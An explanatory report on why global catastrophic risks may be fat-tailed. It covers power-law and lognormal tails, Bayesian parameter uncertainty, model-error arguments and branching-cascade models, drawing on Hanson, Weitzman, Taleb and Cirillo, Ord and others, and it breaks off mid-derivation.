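# Fat-tailed global risks: how uncertainty in global systems makes extreme catastrophes more likely

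## What a fat tail is and what is claimed about global risks

A fat-tailed risk is one whose largest events are rare, but much less rare than experience with ordinary events would suggest. War deaths have a fat tail. A typical war kills some thousands of people, but the Second World War killed tens of millions. Human height does not have one, since no adult is ten times as tall as the average adult. Researchers who study global catastrophes (events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide, with human extinction as the extreme case) have argued since the 2000s that many of the gravest risks are fat-tailed. One common explanation is uncertainty in the world system, which can turn a small shock into a large one and whose rules nobody knows well.

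### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers the largest and rarest events. The easiest way to describe it is with the exceedance probability, $P(X > x)$, the chance that an event of random size $X$ is larger than a given size $x$. Size can mean deaths, money lost or energy released. The exceedance probability falls as $x$ grows, and how fast it falls determines how fat the tail is.

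In an exponential tail, each fixed increase in size multiplies the chance of an event at least that large by the same factor. If going from 10 to 20 cuts the chance to a tenth, so does going from 110 to 120. A distribution is thin-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as an exponential. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is thin-tailed because its tail falls faster than an exponential.

A fat-tailed distribution has a tail that follows a power law: for large $x$, $P(X > x)$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$. Each doubling of $x$ therefore multiplies this probability by the same factor, $2^{-a}$. For example, the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by the same factor from one million to two million as from ten thousand to twenty thousand. The number $a$ is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

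"Heavy-tailed" is the broader term, for any distribution whose tail falls more slowly than every exponential. It includes power laws and the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. Lognormals tend to appear where many independent factors multiply. They can look like power laws over a wide range of sizes, but their tails eventually fall faster than any power law, and their mean is always finite.

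Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) uses "fat tails" only for power laws and for tails so thick that they can't be distinguished from power laws. He avoids the term "heavy tails" and classes the lognormal as neither thin-tailed nor fat-tailed. Other writers count the lognormal as fat-tailed, but in this report it is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed.

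Distributions with the same mean can give very different chances of an extreme event. A power law with exponent 1.5 that starts at size 1 has a mean of 3 and exceeds 100 with probability $100^{-1.5}$, or one in a thousand. An exponential distribution with the same start and mean exceeds 100 with probability $e^{-99/2}$, about 3 in $10^{22}$. The table adds a lognormal with median 1 and mean 3.

| Size exceeded | Power law, exponent 1.5 | Lognormal | Exponential |
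|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 in 100 | 6.0 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 in 1,000 | 3 in $10^{22}$ |
| 1,000 | 32 in 1 million | 1.6 in 1 million | 1 in $10^{217}$ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2.6 in 10 billion | 1 in $10^{2171}$ |

At size 10 the three curves are within a factor of six of one another, so someone who had seen only small events would have little basis for choosing between them. By size 100 the exponential is far from the other two, but the lognormal and the power law are still almost equal. Those two differ by a factor of 20 at size 1,000 and by a factor of nearly 4,000 at size 10,000.

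### When the mean is infinite

For a power law that starts at size 1 and has exponent $a$, the mean is $a/(a-1)$, provided $a$ is greater than 1. If the exponent is 1.1, the mean is 11. If the exponent is 1 or below, there is no finite mean, and the average of a growing sample never settles because occasionally an event is large enough to raise it again.

The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses earthquakes to illustrate an exponent of 1, which is roughly the exponent for the energy they release. Quakes with energies between E/2 and E are twice as common as quakes between E and 2E, but each releases half as much energy, so every such doubling band releases the same total. Each band contributes less than the one below it when the exponent is above 1, so the sum converges, and more when the exponent is below 1. Hanson reports an exponent of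 0.41 for deaths in wars, so each doubling band of war sizes accounts for about one and a half times the expected deaths of the band below it.

This can't go on forever, since no war can kill more people than there are. A bound like world population makes the mean finite whatever the exponent is, but a finite mean can still be poorly determined. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, the smallest event kills one person, the world holds 8 billion people, and any event whose size would exceed that number kills everyone. The median event then kills four people. The mean is about 179,000, and half of it comes from the outcome in which everyone dies, which happens about once in 89,000 events. Doubling the population raises the mean by about two-fifths, even though ordinary events are unchanged. So when the exponent is below 1, the expected harm depends mostly on where the bound lies and how the curve behaves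 close to it, and nobody has data on events of that size.

### Three numbers for one tail

Papers on this subject measure tails in different ways, so comparing them requires checking which number each one reports. Some give the exponent of the exceedance probability, which is the type used below unless otherwise stated. Others give the exponent of the density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. This exponent is larger by 1, because differentiating $x^{-a}$ yields a multiple of $x^{-(a+1)}$. Work in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, usually gives a shape parameter $\xi$ (xi). For a power law, $\xi$ equals $1/a$, so a fatter tail has a larger $\xi$ but a smaller exponent.

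| | Exceedance exponent | Density exponent | Shape parameter $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Deaths in wars | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.44 |
| Infinite mean | 1 or less | 2 or less | 1 or more |
| Infinite variance | 2 or less | 3 or less | 0.5 or more |

Confusing the two exponents can make an infinite mean appear finite, as when a reader mistakes a density exponent of 1.8 for an exceedance exponent.

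### How researchers fit and test a tail

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so for a long time researchers tested for one by drawing a line through the data. But such a line nearly always looks like a good fit. In 2007, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a more careful procedure with four steps.

The first is to choose a threshold, $x_{\min}$, and ignore everything smaller, since real records seldom follow a power law all the way down. A low threshold lets in events that do not belong to the tail, while a high one throws away scarce data. The usual compromise is the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the record. Next comes maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. For $n$ events above the threshold the answer is

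$$a = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

with a standard error of about $a/\sqrt{n}$. The third step checks the fit. The researcher simulates many artificial records from the fitted law, fits each in the same way, and counts how often they stray from their own curves as far as the real record strays from its curve. If that almost never happens, the power law is a bad description. Last, the researcher compares the power law with rivals such as the lognormal, by asking under which curve the data are more probable.

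Even after a successful fit, the frequency of extreme events remains very uncertain. With 100 events above the threshold and an estimated exponent of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15, so any exponent from 1.2 to 1.8 is plausible. Across that range, the expected frequency of an event a thousand times the threshold falls from about one in 4,000 events to one in 250,000.

Comparing curves often fails to show which fits better, too. A lognormal behaves like a power law whose exponent rises with size. For the lognormal in the first table, the local exponent is about 1.3 at size 10, 2.3 at size 100 and 3.3 at size 1,000. This rise is easy to miss over a short range of noisy data, and missing it causes the largest errors in estimates for events bigger than any on record. Hanson concedes that the published exponents hold only within the range of the data and that the lognormal is a plausible alternative,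 and treats the power law as a reference case.

### The claim, taken apart

With these terms in hand, the claim about global risks comes to five statements:

1. Global systems amplify shocks, so that a small disturbance can have effects out of all proportion to its size.
2. Nobody knows the rules and parameters of these systems well.
3. Amplification fattens the tail of what actually happens.
4. Ignorance fattens the tail of what a careful forecaster should expect.
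5. The resulting tail is fat enough for rare extremes to carry much of the expected harm.

A reader can accept the first four claims and reject the fifth. A tail that has been made fatter may still be only lognormal. Even a genuine power law is not enough to establish the fifth claim, because the share of expected harm that comes from the largest events depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, the largest one in a thousand events account for 53 percent of the expected harm. With 1.5 they account for 10 percent, and with 3 just 1 percent, which is hardly more than the 0.6 percent for the exponential in the first table.

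The third statement rests on a simple mathematical relation. If damage grows as some power $c$ of the size of the shock, the tail exponent of the damage is that of the shock divided by $c$. Hanson lists an exponent of about 1 for the energy of earthquakes and 0.41 for their deaths. If deaths depended on energy alone, they would rise as roughly the 2.4th power of energy, so a quake with twice the energy would kill more than five times as many people. Hanson observes that exponents tend to be highest for energy, lower for economic loss and lowest for deaths, and suggests that the pattern "may (but does not necessarily)" reflect social collapse after large disasters. Deaths also depend on whether a quake strikes a desert or a city, and on how people there have built their houses. Such differences can fatten a tail even if society does not collapse.

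### Two kinds of uncertainty

This argument uses "uncertainty" in two senses. System uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains even for someone who knows the system's rules, because the system amplifies small differences. Knowledge uncertainty is the spread that comes from not knowing the rules or the parameters.

Suppose each case of a new infection infects one other person on average. Because of system uncertainty, an observer who knows this average still cannot predict whether the first case will lead to no others or to thousands, since that depends on chance in the first few transmissions. Now suppose the observer does not know whether the average is 0.8 or 2. A sensible forecast has to cover both possibilities, so it includes a chance of a very large epidemic, even though the observer's ignorance does not make the pathogen more infectious.

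Records of past wars or epidemics bear directly on system uncertainty, but much less on what forecasters should believe about a technology that does not exist yet. Research can reduce knowledge uncertainty, and may well show that a danger was smaller than feared, but system uncertainty falls only if somebody changes the system. The claim that "uncertainty makes catastrophes more likely" can mean either that catastrophes happen more often or that a forecaster should give them more probability than a single best-guess model would. The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" on cost-benefit analysis concerns the second meaning.

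### Early statements

Hanson's paper is mostly about the first reading. It compares a disaster to a slip on a staircase, where the main danger is that one slip may cause another, and so on to the bottom. Modern production needs electricity, water, food, transport and many other specialised systems, and if any one of them fails for long, the rest can fail too. A severe crisis also weakens people's incentive to cooperate, which depends largely on their expecting to deal with one another again. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to stay alive. Others then expect to get away with theft, and still others stop making investments that thieves might take.

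According to Hanson, some kinds of disaster have much more dangerous tails than others. The paper lists power-law exponents of 12 for the energy of windstorms, 1.35 to 1.4 for deaths from floods, tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.58 for hurricanes, 0.41 for earthquakes and wars, and 0.26 for whooping cough and measles. The conclusion that most expected deaths lie in the very largest events follows only if the exponent is below 1 and the power law holds for events that large. Hanson extends the curve for wars as far as human extinction. The argument hardly depends on ignorance of the parameters.

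The paper became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book loosely defined asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and future technologies as risks of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". This definition put the largest events of each kind, which had mostly belonged to separate fields, on a single scale of severity.

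Dennis Pamlin of the Global Challenges Foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute stated the claim more fully in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), which the foundation published. Their subject is "infinite impact", in which civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, or all human life ends. They argue that complex systems are often stable only within certain boundaries, and that a system pushed past them may jump to a new stable state or keep changing for a long time before it finds one. In their view, none of the twelve risks is likely to produce an infinite impact directly, but a lesser disaster could push society and ecosystems past a threshold that leads to one. They tentatively set this threshold at the fairly quick death of two billion people, a number experts suggested during the project. Their historical example is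 the First World War, in which the death of one Austrian nobleman led to Australians fighting Turks.

That argument is about system uncertainty. In the same discussion, Pamlin and Armstrong criticise economists for modelling price movements with thin-tailed distributions, and repeat a Lehman Brothers employee's remark in August 2007 that supposedly once-in-10,000-years events had occurred on three successive days. That remark is about a bad model, so it concerns knowledge uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty overlap here, since a modeller who assumes that shocks are independent will miss any amplification. But they are separate reasons to expect extremes, and Pamlin and Armstrong move from one to the other without saying so.

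A system with a sharp boundary also need not have a fat tail. Instead of following a power law, its disasters could be mostly small, with a few total ones and almost nothing in between. The source's rough estimates, which are labelled as placeholders, imply that crossing the threshold nearly always stops short of an infinite impact. For nuclear war, the estimated chance of reaching the threshold within 100 years is 5 percent and the chance of an infinite impact is 0.005 percent, a ratio of a thousand to one. For pandemics the figures are 5 percent and 0.0001 percent, or fifty thousand to one, mainly because a disease leaves infrastructure standing. For asteroids the ratio is about 77 to one.

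Pamlin and Armstrong give a tail exponent of 0.26 for pandemics and infer that, if it holds in future, most people who die in epidemics will probably die in the single largest one. Hanson lists the same value for whooping cough and measles, and two diseases are a narrow basis for a claim about every future pandemic.

They give better support for the second statement in the list, that nobody knows these systems well. For each risk, they ask how well anyone understands the path from the present to an infinite impact, how much data exists, and what kind of probability estimates others have made. Asteroid impacts rate well, with many estimates and transparent methods. A collapse of the global economic and political system rates badly because the system has too many interacting parts, has been this interconnected for only a few years, and keeps changing while people study it. They found no estimate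 of the chance that such a collapse would pass the threshold, and they entered "not available" for both probabilities.

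## Probability theory: how not knowing the parameters fattens a forecast

The fourth of the five statements, that ignorance fattens the tail of a careful forecast, is the easiest to check because it is mathematical. A forecaster who doesn't know a model's parameters can get a predictive distribution by averaging the model's predictions over every value the parameters might have, with more weight on the more plausible values. Many published forecasts skip this step. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) notes that probabilistic forecasts usually account for the randomness of the outcome but not for uncertainty about the forecast itself. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses a predictive distribution because simply extrapolating to extreme levels may understate how uncertain future extremes are.

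### From an exponential to a power law

Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, so a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-\lambda x}$. The rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the tail falls, and the average loss is $1/\lambda$. If the forecaster knows $\lambda$ is 1, a loss above 20 has probability $e^{-20}$, about 2 in a billion.

If the forecaster instead thinks $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its expected value is still 1, but the chance of a loss above 20 is half of $e^{-10}$ plus half of $e^{-30}$, or about 23 in a million. That is 11,000 times the 2 in a billion when $\lambda$ is known to be 1. A lower rate adds much more to the chance than a higher rate removes, because a higher rate can remove at most that 2 in a billion.

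This tail is still thin, since far enough out it simply follows the exponential with rate 0.5. To get a power law, the forecaster has to give some weight to rates all the way down to zero. The gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers, does this and keeps the algebra easy. With shape 2 and mean 1, its density is $4\lambda e^{-2\lambda}$, and averaging over it gives

$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\,4\lambda e^{-2\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{4}{(2+x)^2} = \left(1+\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-2}$$

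For large $x$ this is a power law with exponent 2. A loss above 20 now has probability 1/121, or 0.8 percent, which is four million times the probability when the rate is known to be 1.

Part of that increase comes from the higher average loss, which is 2 in the new forecast instead of 1. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2 exceeds 20 about 45 times in a million, so the higher mean accounts for a factor of about 22,000 and the fatter tail for a further factor of about 180. For larger losses, the tail's shape matters much more. The forecaster gives rates below 0.1 a probability of less than 2 percent, but those rates account for about 65 percent of the chance of a loss above 20.

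### Why more data thins the tail without removing it

If the forecaster then observes $n$ losses that add up to $S$, Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution for the rate, and the forecast becomes

$$P(X > x) = \left(1+\frac{x}{2+S}\right)^{-(2+n)}$$

The table shows what happens if the observed losses average 1.

| Losses observed | Tail exponent | Chance of a loss above 20 | Chance of a loss above 100 |
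|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 in 100 | 3.8 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 12 | 7.7 in 1 million | 2.3 in $10^{12}$ |
| 100 | 102 | 12 in 1 billion | 5.4 in $10^{31}$ |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.5 in 1 billion | 4.0 in $10^{42}$ |
| Rate certain to be 1 | none (exponential) | 2.1 in 1 billion | 3.7 in $10^{44}$ |

Each observation adds 1 to the exponent. If the true rate $\lambda$ were very low, losses would usually be huge, and the chance of one landing near 1 would be roughly proportional to $\lambda$. So $n$ ordinary losses multiply the plausibility of a very low rate by about $\lambda^n$. This factor is tiny but never zero, and it shrinks only as a power of $\lambda$.

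After 100 observations the forecast is still a power law, and it makes a loss above 100 more than ten trillion times as likely as the exponential does. But the probability is still only 5 in $10^{31}$, which is too small to matter. Extreme losses matter only when evidence is scarce, because only then is the exponent small enough.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, obtained the same effect from a normal distribution. The variable in this model is the growth of consumption after subtracting climate damage. Its mean is known, but its standard deviation $s$ is not, and the forecaster starts from a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) proportional to $s^{-k}$. After $n$ observations with average squared deviation $v$ from the mean $\mu$, the forecast for an outcome $y$ has a density proportional to

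$$\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{nv}\right)^{-(n+k)/2}$$

This is a Student t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. Weitzman gives the tail exponent of the density as $n+k$, so the exponent for the probability of exceeding a given value is $n+k-1$.

With $k=1$ and ten observations whose average squared deviation is 1, the forecast probability of an outcome more than 5 above the mean is 2.7 in 10,000. Under a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, it is 2.9 in 10 million. After 100 observations with the same spread, the forecast probability falls to about 1.2 in a million, about four times the normal one.

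The result doesn't require a normal distribution. Weitzman's argument also covers outcomes confined to a fixed range, provided the forecaster doesn't know how wide the range is. The unknown scale creates the power-law tail, which Weitzman argues can dominate a cost-benefit analysis.

Weitzman loosely interprets $n$ as the amount of evidence, with each observation representing something like a scientific study, and $k$ as the strength of prior knowledge. On this reading, asteroids have a high $n$ because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. Genetically modified crops have a high $k$ because countless combinations of genes have already been exposed to natural selection and very few have survived. Climate change has a low $n$ and a low $k$. Weitzman extends the comparison with crops to synthetic biology, but admits that it may be "little more than raw intuition". The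 argument also concerns genes escaping by accident, so it gives much less reassurance about someone deliberately designing a dangerous organism.

### Errors in the estimates of error

These examples assume that the forecaster doesn't know the parameter but knows exactly how uncertain to be about it. Taleb and Cirillo (2025) reject that assumption in *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox*, because any estimate has a margin of error, which is itself an estimate with its own error, and so on without end. They conclude that a forecast must have a heavier tail than the data behind it, even when the data look thin-tailed.

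How much heavier the tails become depends on how fast the errors shrink from one layer to the next. Taleb and Cirillo (2019) work through the main cases in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*. They start with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fraction. The forecast is then the average of two normal curves. If the fraction is itself uncertain in the same way, the forecast is the average of four curves, and after $n$ layers it is the average of $2^n$.

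Suppose first that the fractional error $\epsilon$ is the same at every layer. The variance is then multiplied by $(1+\epsilon^2)^n$, which grows without limit however small $\epsilon$ is. With 25 layers of 1 percent error, an outcome more than ten standard deviations above the mean is about 3,300 times as probable as under the original normal curve. With 25 layers of 10 percent error it is $3.6\times10^{18}$ times as probable, which still comes to only about 3 in 100,000. (The paper's captions attach these two sets of figures to the wrong error rates.)

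The effect is much milder if the errors shrink with each layer. When the first error is 20 percent and each later error is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance settles at 1.23 times its original value, and the fourth moment, a measure that gives great weight to extremes, settles at a little over three times its original value. The standard deviation can't exceed about 6.7 times the original, however many layers there are. The far tail therefore still falls as fast as a normal curve, and is thin by the definitions used here. The tail is also thin when the errors are constant but the number of layers is finite. Taleb and Cirillo call such tails fat because their paper uses the term for any tail thicker than a normal distribution's, a looser usage than in Taleb's book.

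The explosive case therefore needs an unlimited number of layers, with errors that never fade. This strong assumption implies that the forecaster doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the spread, which is plainly false for human height and perhaps close to true for a technology nobody has built. Taleb had accepted in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) that a forecaster may stop the regress, provided they state that the stopping point is an assumption rather than a statistical result.

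The 2019 paper arrives at a true power law only through an approximation. With many layers of persistent error, the precision (1 divided by the variance) approximately follows a lognormal distribution. The resulting integral has no simple solution, so Taleb and Cirillo replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution of the same relative spread, which yields a Student t. Extreme outcomes come from very low precision, where the gamma has more weight than the lognormal. Taleb and Cirillo defend the replacement as cautious because the lognormal has the heavier right tail, but that tail corresponds to high precision. With the lognormal, the forecast has a heavy tail but not a fat one, and all its moments are finite.

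### How much the prior decides

Few people could say whether a gamma or a lognormal distribution better describes their uncertainty about a rate, but the choice can greatly change the probability of extreme losses. In the exponential example, a gamma belief with mean 1 and shape 2 gave a 0.8 percent probability of a loss above 20. A lognormal belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.1 percent. For a loss above 100, the gamma belief gives 3.8 in 10,000 and the lognormal gives 3 in 10 million, a more than thousandfold difference.

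If the forecaster can rule out rates below 0.5, the tail is thin again, and a loss above 20 has a probability of at most 45 in a million. The power law comes entirely from beliefs about rates close to zero, and ordinary losses are poor evidence about those rates.

Weitzman's result depends on the prior in the same way. There is a good reason to use priors of the form $s^{-k}$, which is that only they stay the same when the unit of measurement changes. But they don't fall off fast enough at large $s$ to prevent a power law. Weitzman concedes that a prior that falls faster than any power of $1/s$ would remove the infinite result, but replies that the finite answer would then depend on the details of that prior. This seems right, but it means that the fatness of the tail depends on a judgement about the prior and can't be determined by mathematics alone.

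*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) uses climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to illustrate the problem. Weitzman fits a power law and a normal curve to the same two points: a 50 percent chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance that it is at least 4.5°C. Both curves agree with what most people would regard as the evidence, but the power law gives a 1.4 percent chance of 10°C or more and the normal curve gives 7 in 10 million, a 20,000-fold difference.

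The choice of an upper limit on losses matters more when the tail is fatter. In the gamma example with shape 2, capping every loss at 100 lowers the expected loss by only 2 percent, so where the cap is set hardly matters. With shape 1, which represents a vaguer belief, the tail exponent is also 1 and the expected loss is infinite without a cap. A cap at 100 makes it 4.6, and a cap at 10,000 makes it 9.2. Weitzman replies to critics who want to cut off the tail that doing so makes the expected loss finite, but its value still depends on where they cut.

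Deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the loss in Weitzman's problem has no obvious limit, because it includes the value of everything a catastrophe might destroy. Even a cap on deaths leaves the probabilities of smaller death tolls unchanged. Thinning the tail requires a limit on the unknown parameter, which is much harder to justify than a limit on the loss.

### When the whole calculation may be wrong

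Forecasters can also be wrong about the model itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that its argument is sound. Writing $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

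Suppose that engineers calculate the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that their argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which makes up almost all of the total and is a thousand times the engineers' figure.

Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that offers a rough check on the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine. Their most striking example is a physics error in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4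 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

They also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. One analysis put the risk that the collider would produce a dangerous form of matter, able to convert the whole Earth, at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument relied on the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger danger.

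That outcome shows the argument's weak point, the chance of catastrophe if the assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose one in 1,000 as an illustration and admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. If it were one in a billion, the flaw would make no difference. They consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk, and reply that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. They are right, but this doesn't establish how much higher the risk is.

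Still, the argument is a good reason to distrust extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so the figure is a poor guide to the overall risk. Independent arguments are more useful. Mangano and Steven Giddings had published a safety analysis with three layers: black holes should decay, any stable ones should be unable to lose their charge in the way the danger requires, and if both claims failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer covers part of the risk that the previous one is wrong. They also allow for error in their own reasoning.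 If there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and that the one in a billion should therefore be taken at face value, the average is still about one in 10 million.

This argument raises a probability but does not produce a power law. When it is applied to a whole curve of possible losses, the far tail equals the chance that the main model is wrong multiplied by the tail of whatever replaces it, so the result is fat-tailed only if the replacement is.

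### Uncertainty and the threshold for catastrophe

Uncertainty matters even when a forecast has no fat tail. In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) treats a global catastrophe as any event whose severity passes some threshold, and argues that greater uncertainty about severity generally makes a risk more likely to qualify as a global catastrophic risk. Suppose the best guess for severity is 4 and the threshold is 10. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of passing the threshold is one in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2, it is more than one in 1,000. Baum explicitly leaves aside how fat the tail is.

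As Baum states, the extra spread raises the risk only if it includes more severe outcomes. When the best guess is already above the threshold for catastrophe, widening a normal curve makes catastrophe less likely.

For climate change, this uncertainty shifts the burden of proof. Baum criticises definitions that count a risk as catastrophic only if adaptation is impossible. Even at 20°C of warming, people might survive on some coasts and at high altitudes, or they might not, because those places could lack good soil or reliable rain. At more moderate levels of warming, a catastrophe would probably require a complicated chain involving food, conflict and disease, and nobody can say with confidence how likely that is. Baum concludes that climate change should count as a nontrivial global catastrophic risk until research rules this out.

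Baum's conclusion classifies climate change but doesn't estimate the size of the risk. The rule is also quite permissive, because a danger would qualify simply because nobody has studied it, unless the analyst sets a minimum probability. Baum allows for such a minimum, but the analyst would again have to estimate the tail to choose it.

### Ignorance and the world

All of these calculations concern knowledge uncertainty. In the exponential example, the losses come from a thin-tailed process with one fixed rate. If that rate is 1, someone who recorded a million losses would almost certainly never see one above 20. The 0.8 percent reflects what the forecaster knew at the start.

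This probability corresponds to a frequency across many hazards, not within one. If a forecaster faced 1,000 separate hazards whose rates varied as the gamma belief describes, the first loss would exceed 20 in about eight of them. After one loss above 20, the chance that the next loss from the same hazard exceeds 20 rises from 0.8 percent to 27 percent, because the first loss is strong evidence of a low rate. If the losses themselves followed the power law, independently and with known parameters, the chance would stay at 0.8 percent. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore give the same forecast for the next loss but very different forecasts for the one after it.

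Taleb and Cirillo blur this distinction when they write that "the future is structurally more extreme than the past". Their argument supports the weaker claim that forecasters should treat the future as more extreme than the historical record, which is closer to the wording of their 2019 paper. If a thin-tailed process continues unchanged, its future will be as thin-tailed as its past, whatever anyone believes about it.

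The forecast is still the right one for someone who has to act before knowing the rate. In the gamma example, though, there is a 92 percent chance that learning the true rate would lower the estimated probability of a loss above 20, often to almost zero. In the other 8 percent of cases, it would raise the estimate, sometimes to more than one in ten.

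## Models of connected systems: how small shocks grow large

Ignorance alone can give a forecast a fat tail, even if the process behind it is thin-tailed. A separate question is whether real systems also amplify small shocks, and whether this gives their disasters a fat tail. Several simple models show how this could happen. In all of them a small shock can have a huge effect, but the tails differ, and some of the models don't produce a power law.

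### Branching cascades

In the simplest model, each failure causes a random number of others. The seismologist Michio Otsuka applied this model to earthquakes in the 1970s. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) explains his version with dominoes arranged as a branching tree. Each domino stands for a patch of a geological fault, and a falling domino may knock over several others or none. Francis Galton and Henry Watson had worked on the same mathematics in the 1870s because Galton wanted to know why prominent families die out.

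Suppose each failure causes $R$ further failures on average. The first failure then leads to an average of $R$ in the next generation, $R^2$ in the one after that, and $R^t$ in generation $t$. If $R$ is below 1, the mean size of the whole cascade is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The mean cascade size is 2 failures when $R$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. At the critical point, where $R$ is 1, every cascade eventually dies out, but the mean size is infinite. When $R$ is above 1, some cascades continue until nothing is left to break.

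Cascade sizes follow a true power law only at the critical point, where the tail exponent is 1/2. A rough argument explains this exponent. The chance that a critical cascade lasts at least $t$ generations falls as $1/t$. A cascade that lasts that long has usually grown to about $t$ failures per generation, so it contains about $t^2$ failures in total. The chance that the total exceeds $s$ therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{s}$.

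The table assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

| $R$ | Mean size | Chance of more than 100 failures | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 in $10^{11}$ | 1.5 in $10^{88}$ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 in 100 | 1.7 in 100 |
| 1 | infinite | 8.0 in 100 | 2.5 in 100 |

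Below the critical point, sizes follow the same power law up to about $2/(1-R)^2$ failures and then fall off exponentially. This cutoff is 200 failures when $R$ is 0.9 and 20,000 when it is 0.99. The tail is therefore technically thin for every $R$ below 1, but if $R$ is 0.99 and the system has only 10,000 parts, the cutoff is larger than the whole system and the exponential fall-off would not be noticeable.

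### Not knowing how close the critical point is

A forecaster who knows that $R$ is 0.99 still can't predict the size of the next cascade. It has a 37 percent chance of ending with the first failure and a 1.7 percent chance of passing 1,000 failures. This spread is system uncertainty. A forecaster who doesn't know $R$ also faces knowledge uncertainty.

Suppose $R$ is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. The mean cascade sizes are 2, 10 and 100, so the forecast should be their average, about 37. A forecaster who first averages the three values of $R$ gets 0.797, which gives a mean size of about 5. The error is far larger in the tail. The chance of more than 1,000 failures is about one in 180, but using the average $R$ gives about 2 in $10^{14}$. Nearly all of the one-in-180 chance comes from the possibility that $R$ is 0.99.

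A vaguer belief produces a power law. If the forecaster considers every value of $R$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance of more than $n$ failures is close to $1/(2n)$ for large $n$. This distribution has a tail exponent of 1 and an infinite mean, even though the tail is thin for each $R$ below 1. As with the gamma example in the previous section, the result depends on a small part of the belief. Ruling out values of $R$ above 0.99 would reduce the mean forecast from infinity to 4.7 failures.

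So measuring $R$ directly is valuable, and engineers can do this for power lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) assumes $R$ is below 1 in cascading blackouts, and reports that estimating it requires much less data than estimating the distribution of total sizes. But the estimate has to be more precise the closer $R$ is to 1. Raising $R$ from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly changes the mean total size, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the mean.

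### Growth that stops at random

A power law doesn't require a critical point. Suppose that a disaster starts at size 1 and grows exponentially at rate $g$, so its size after time $t$ is $e^{gt}$. Suppose also that it has a constant chance $h$ per unit of time of stopping. The chance that it is still growing at time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$. To exceed size $x$, it has to keep growing until time $(\ln x)/g$, so

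$$P(X > x) = e^{-h(\ln x)/g} = x^{-h/g}$$

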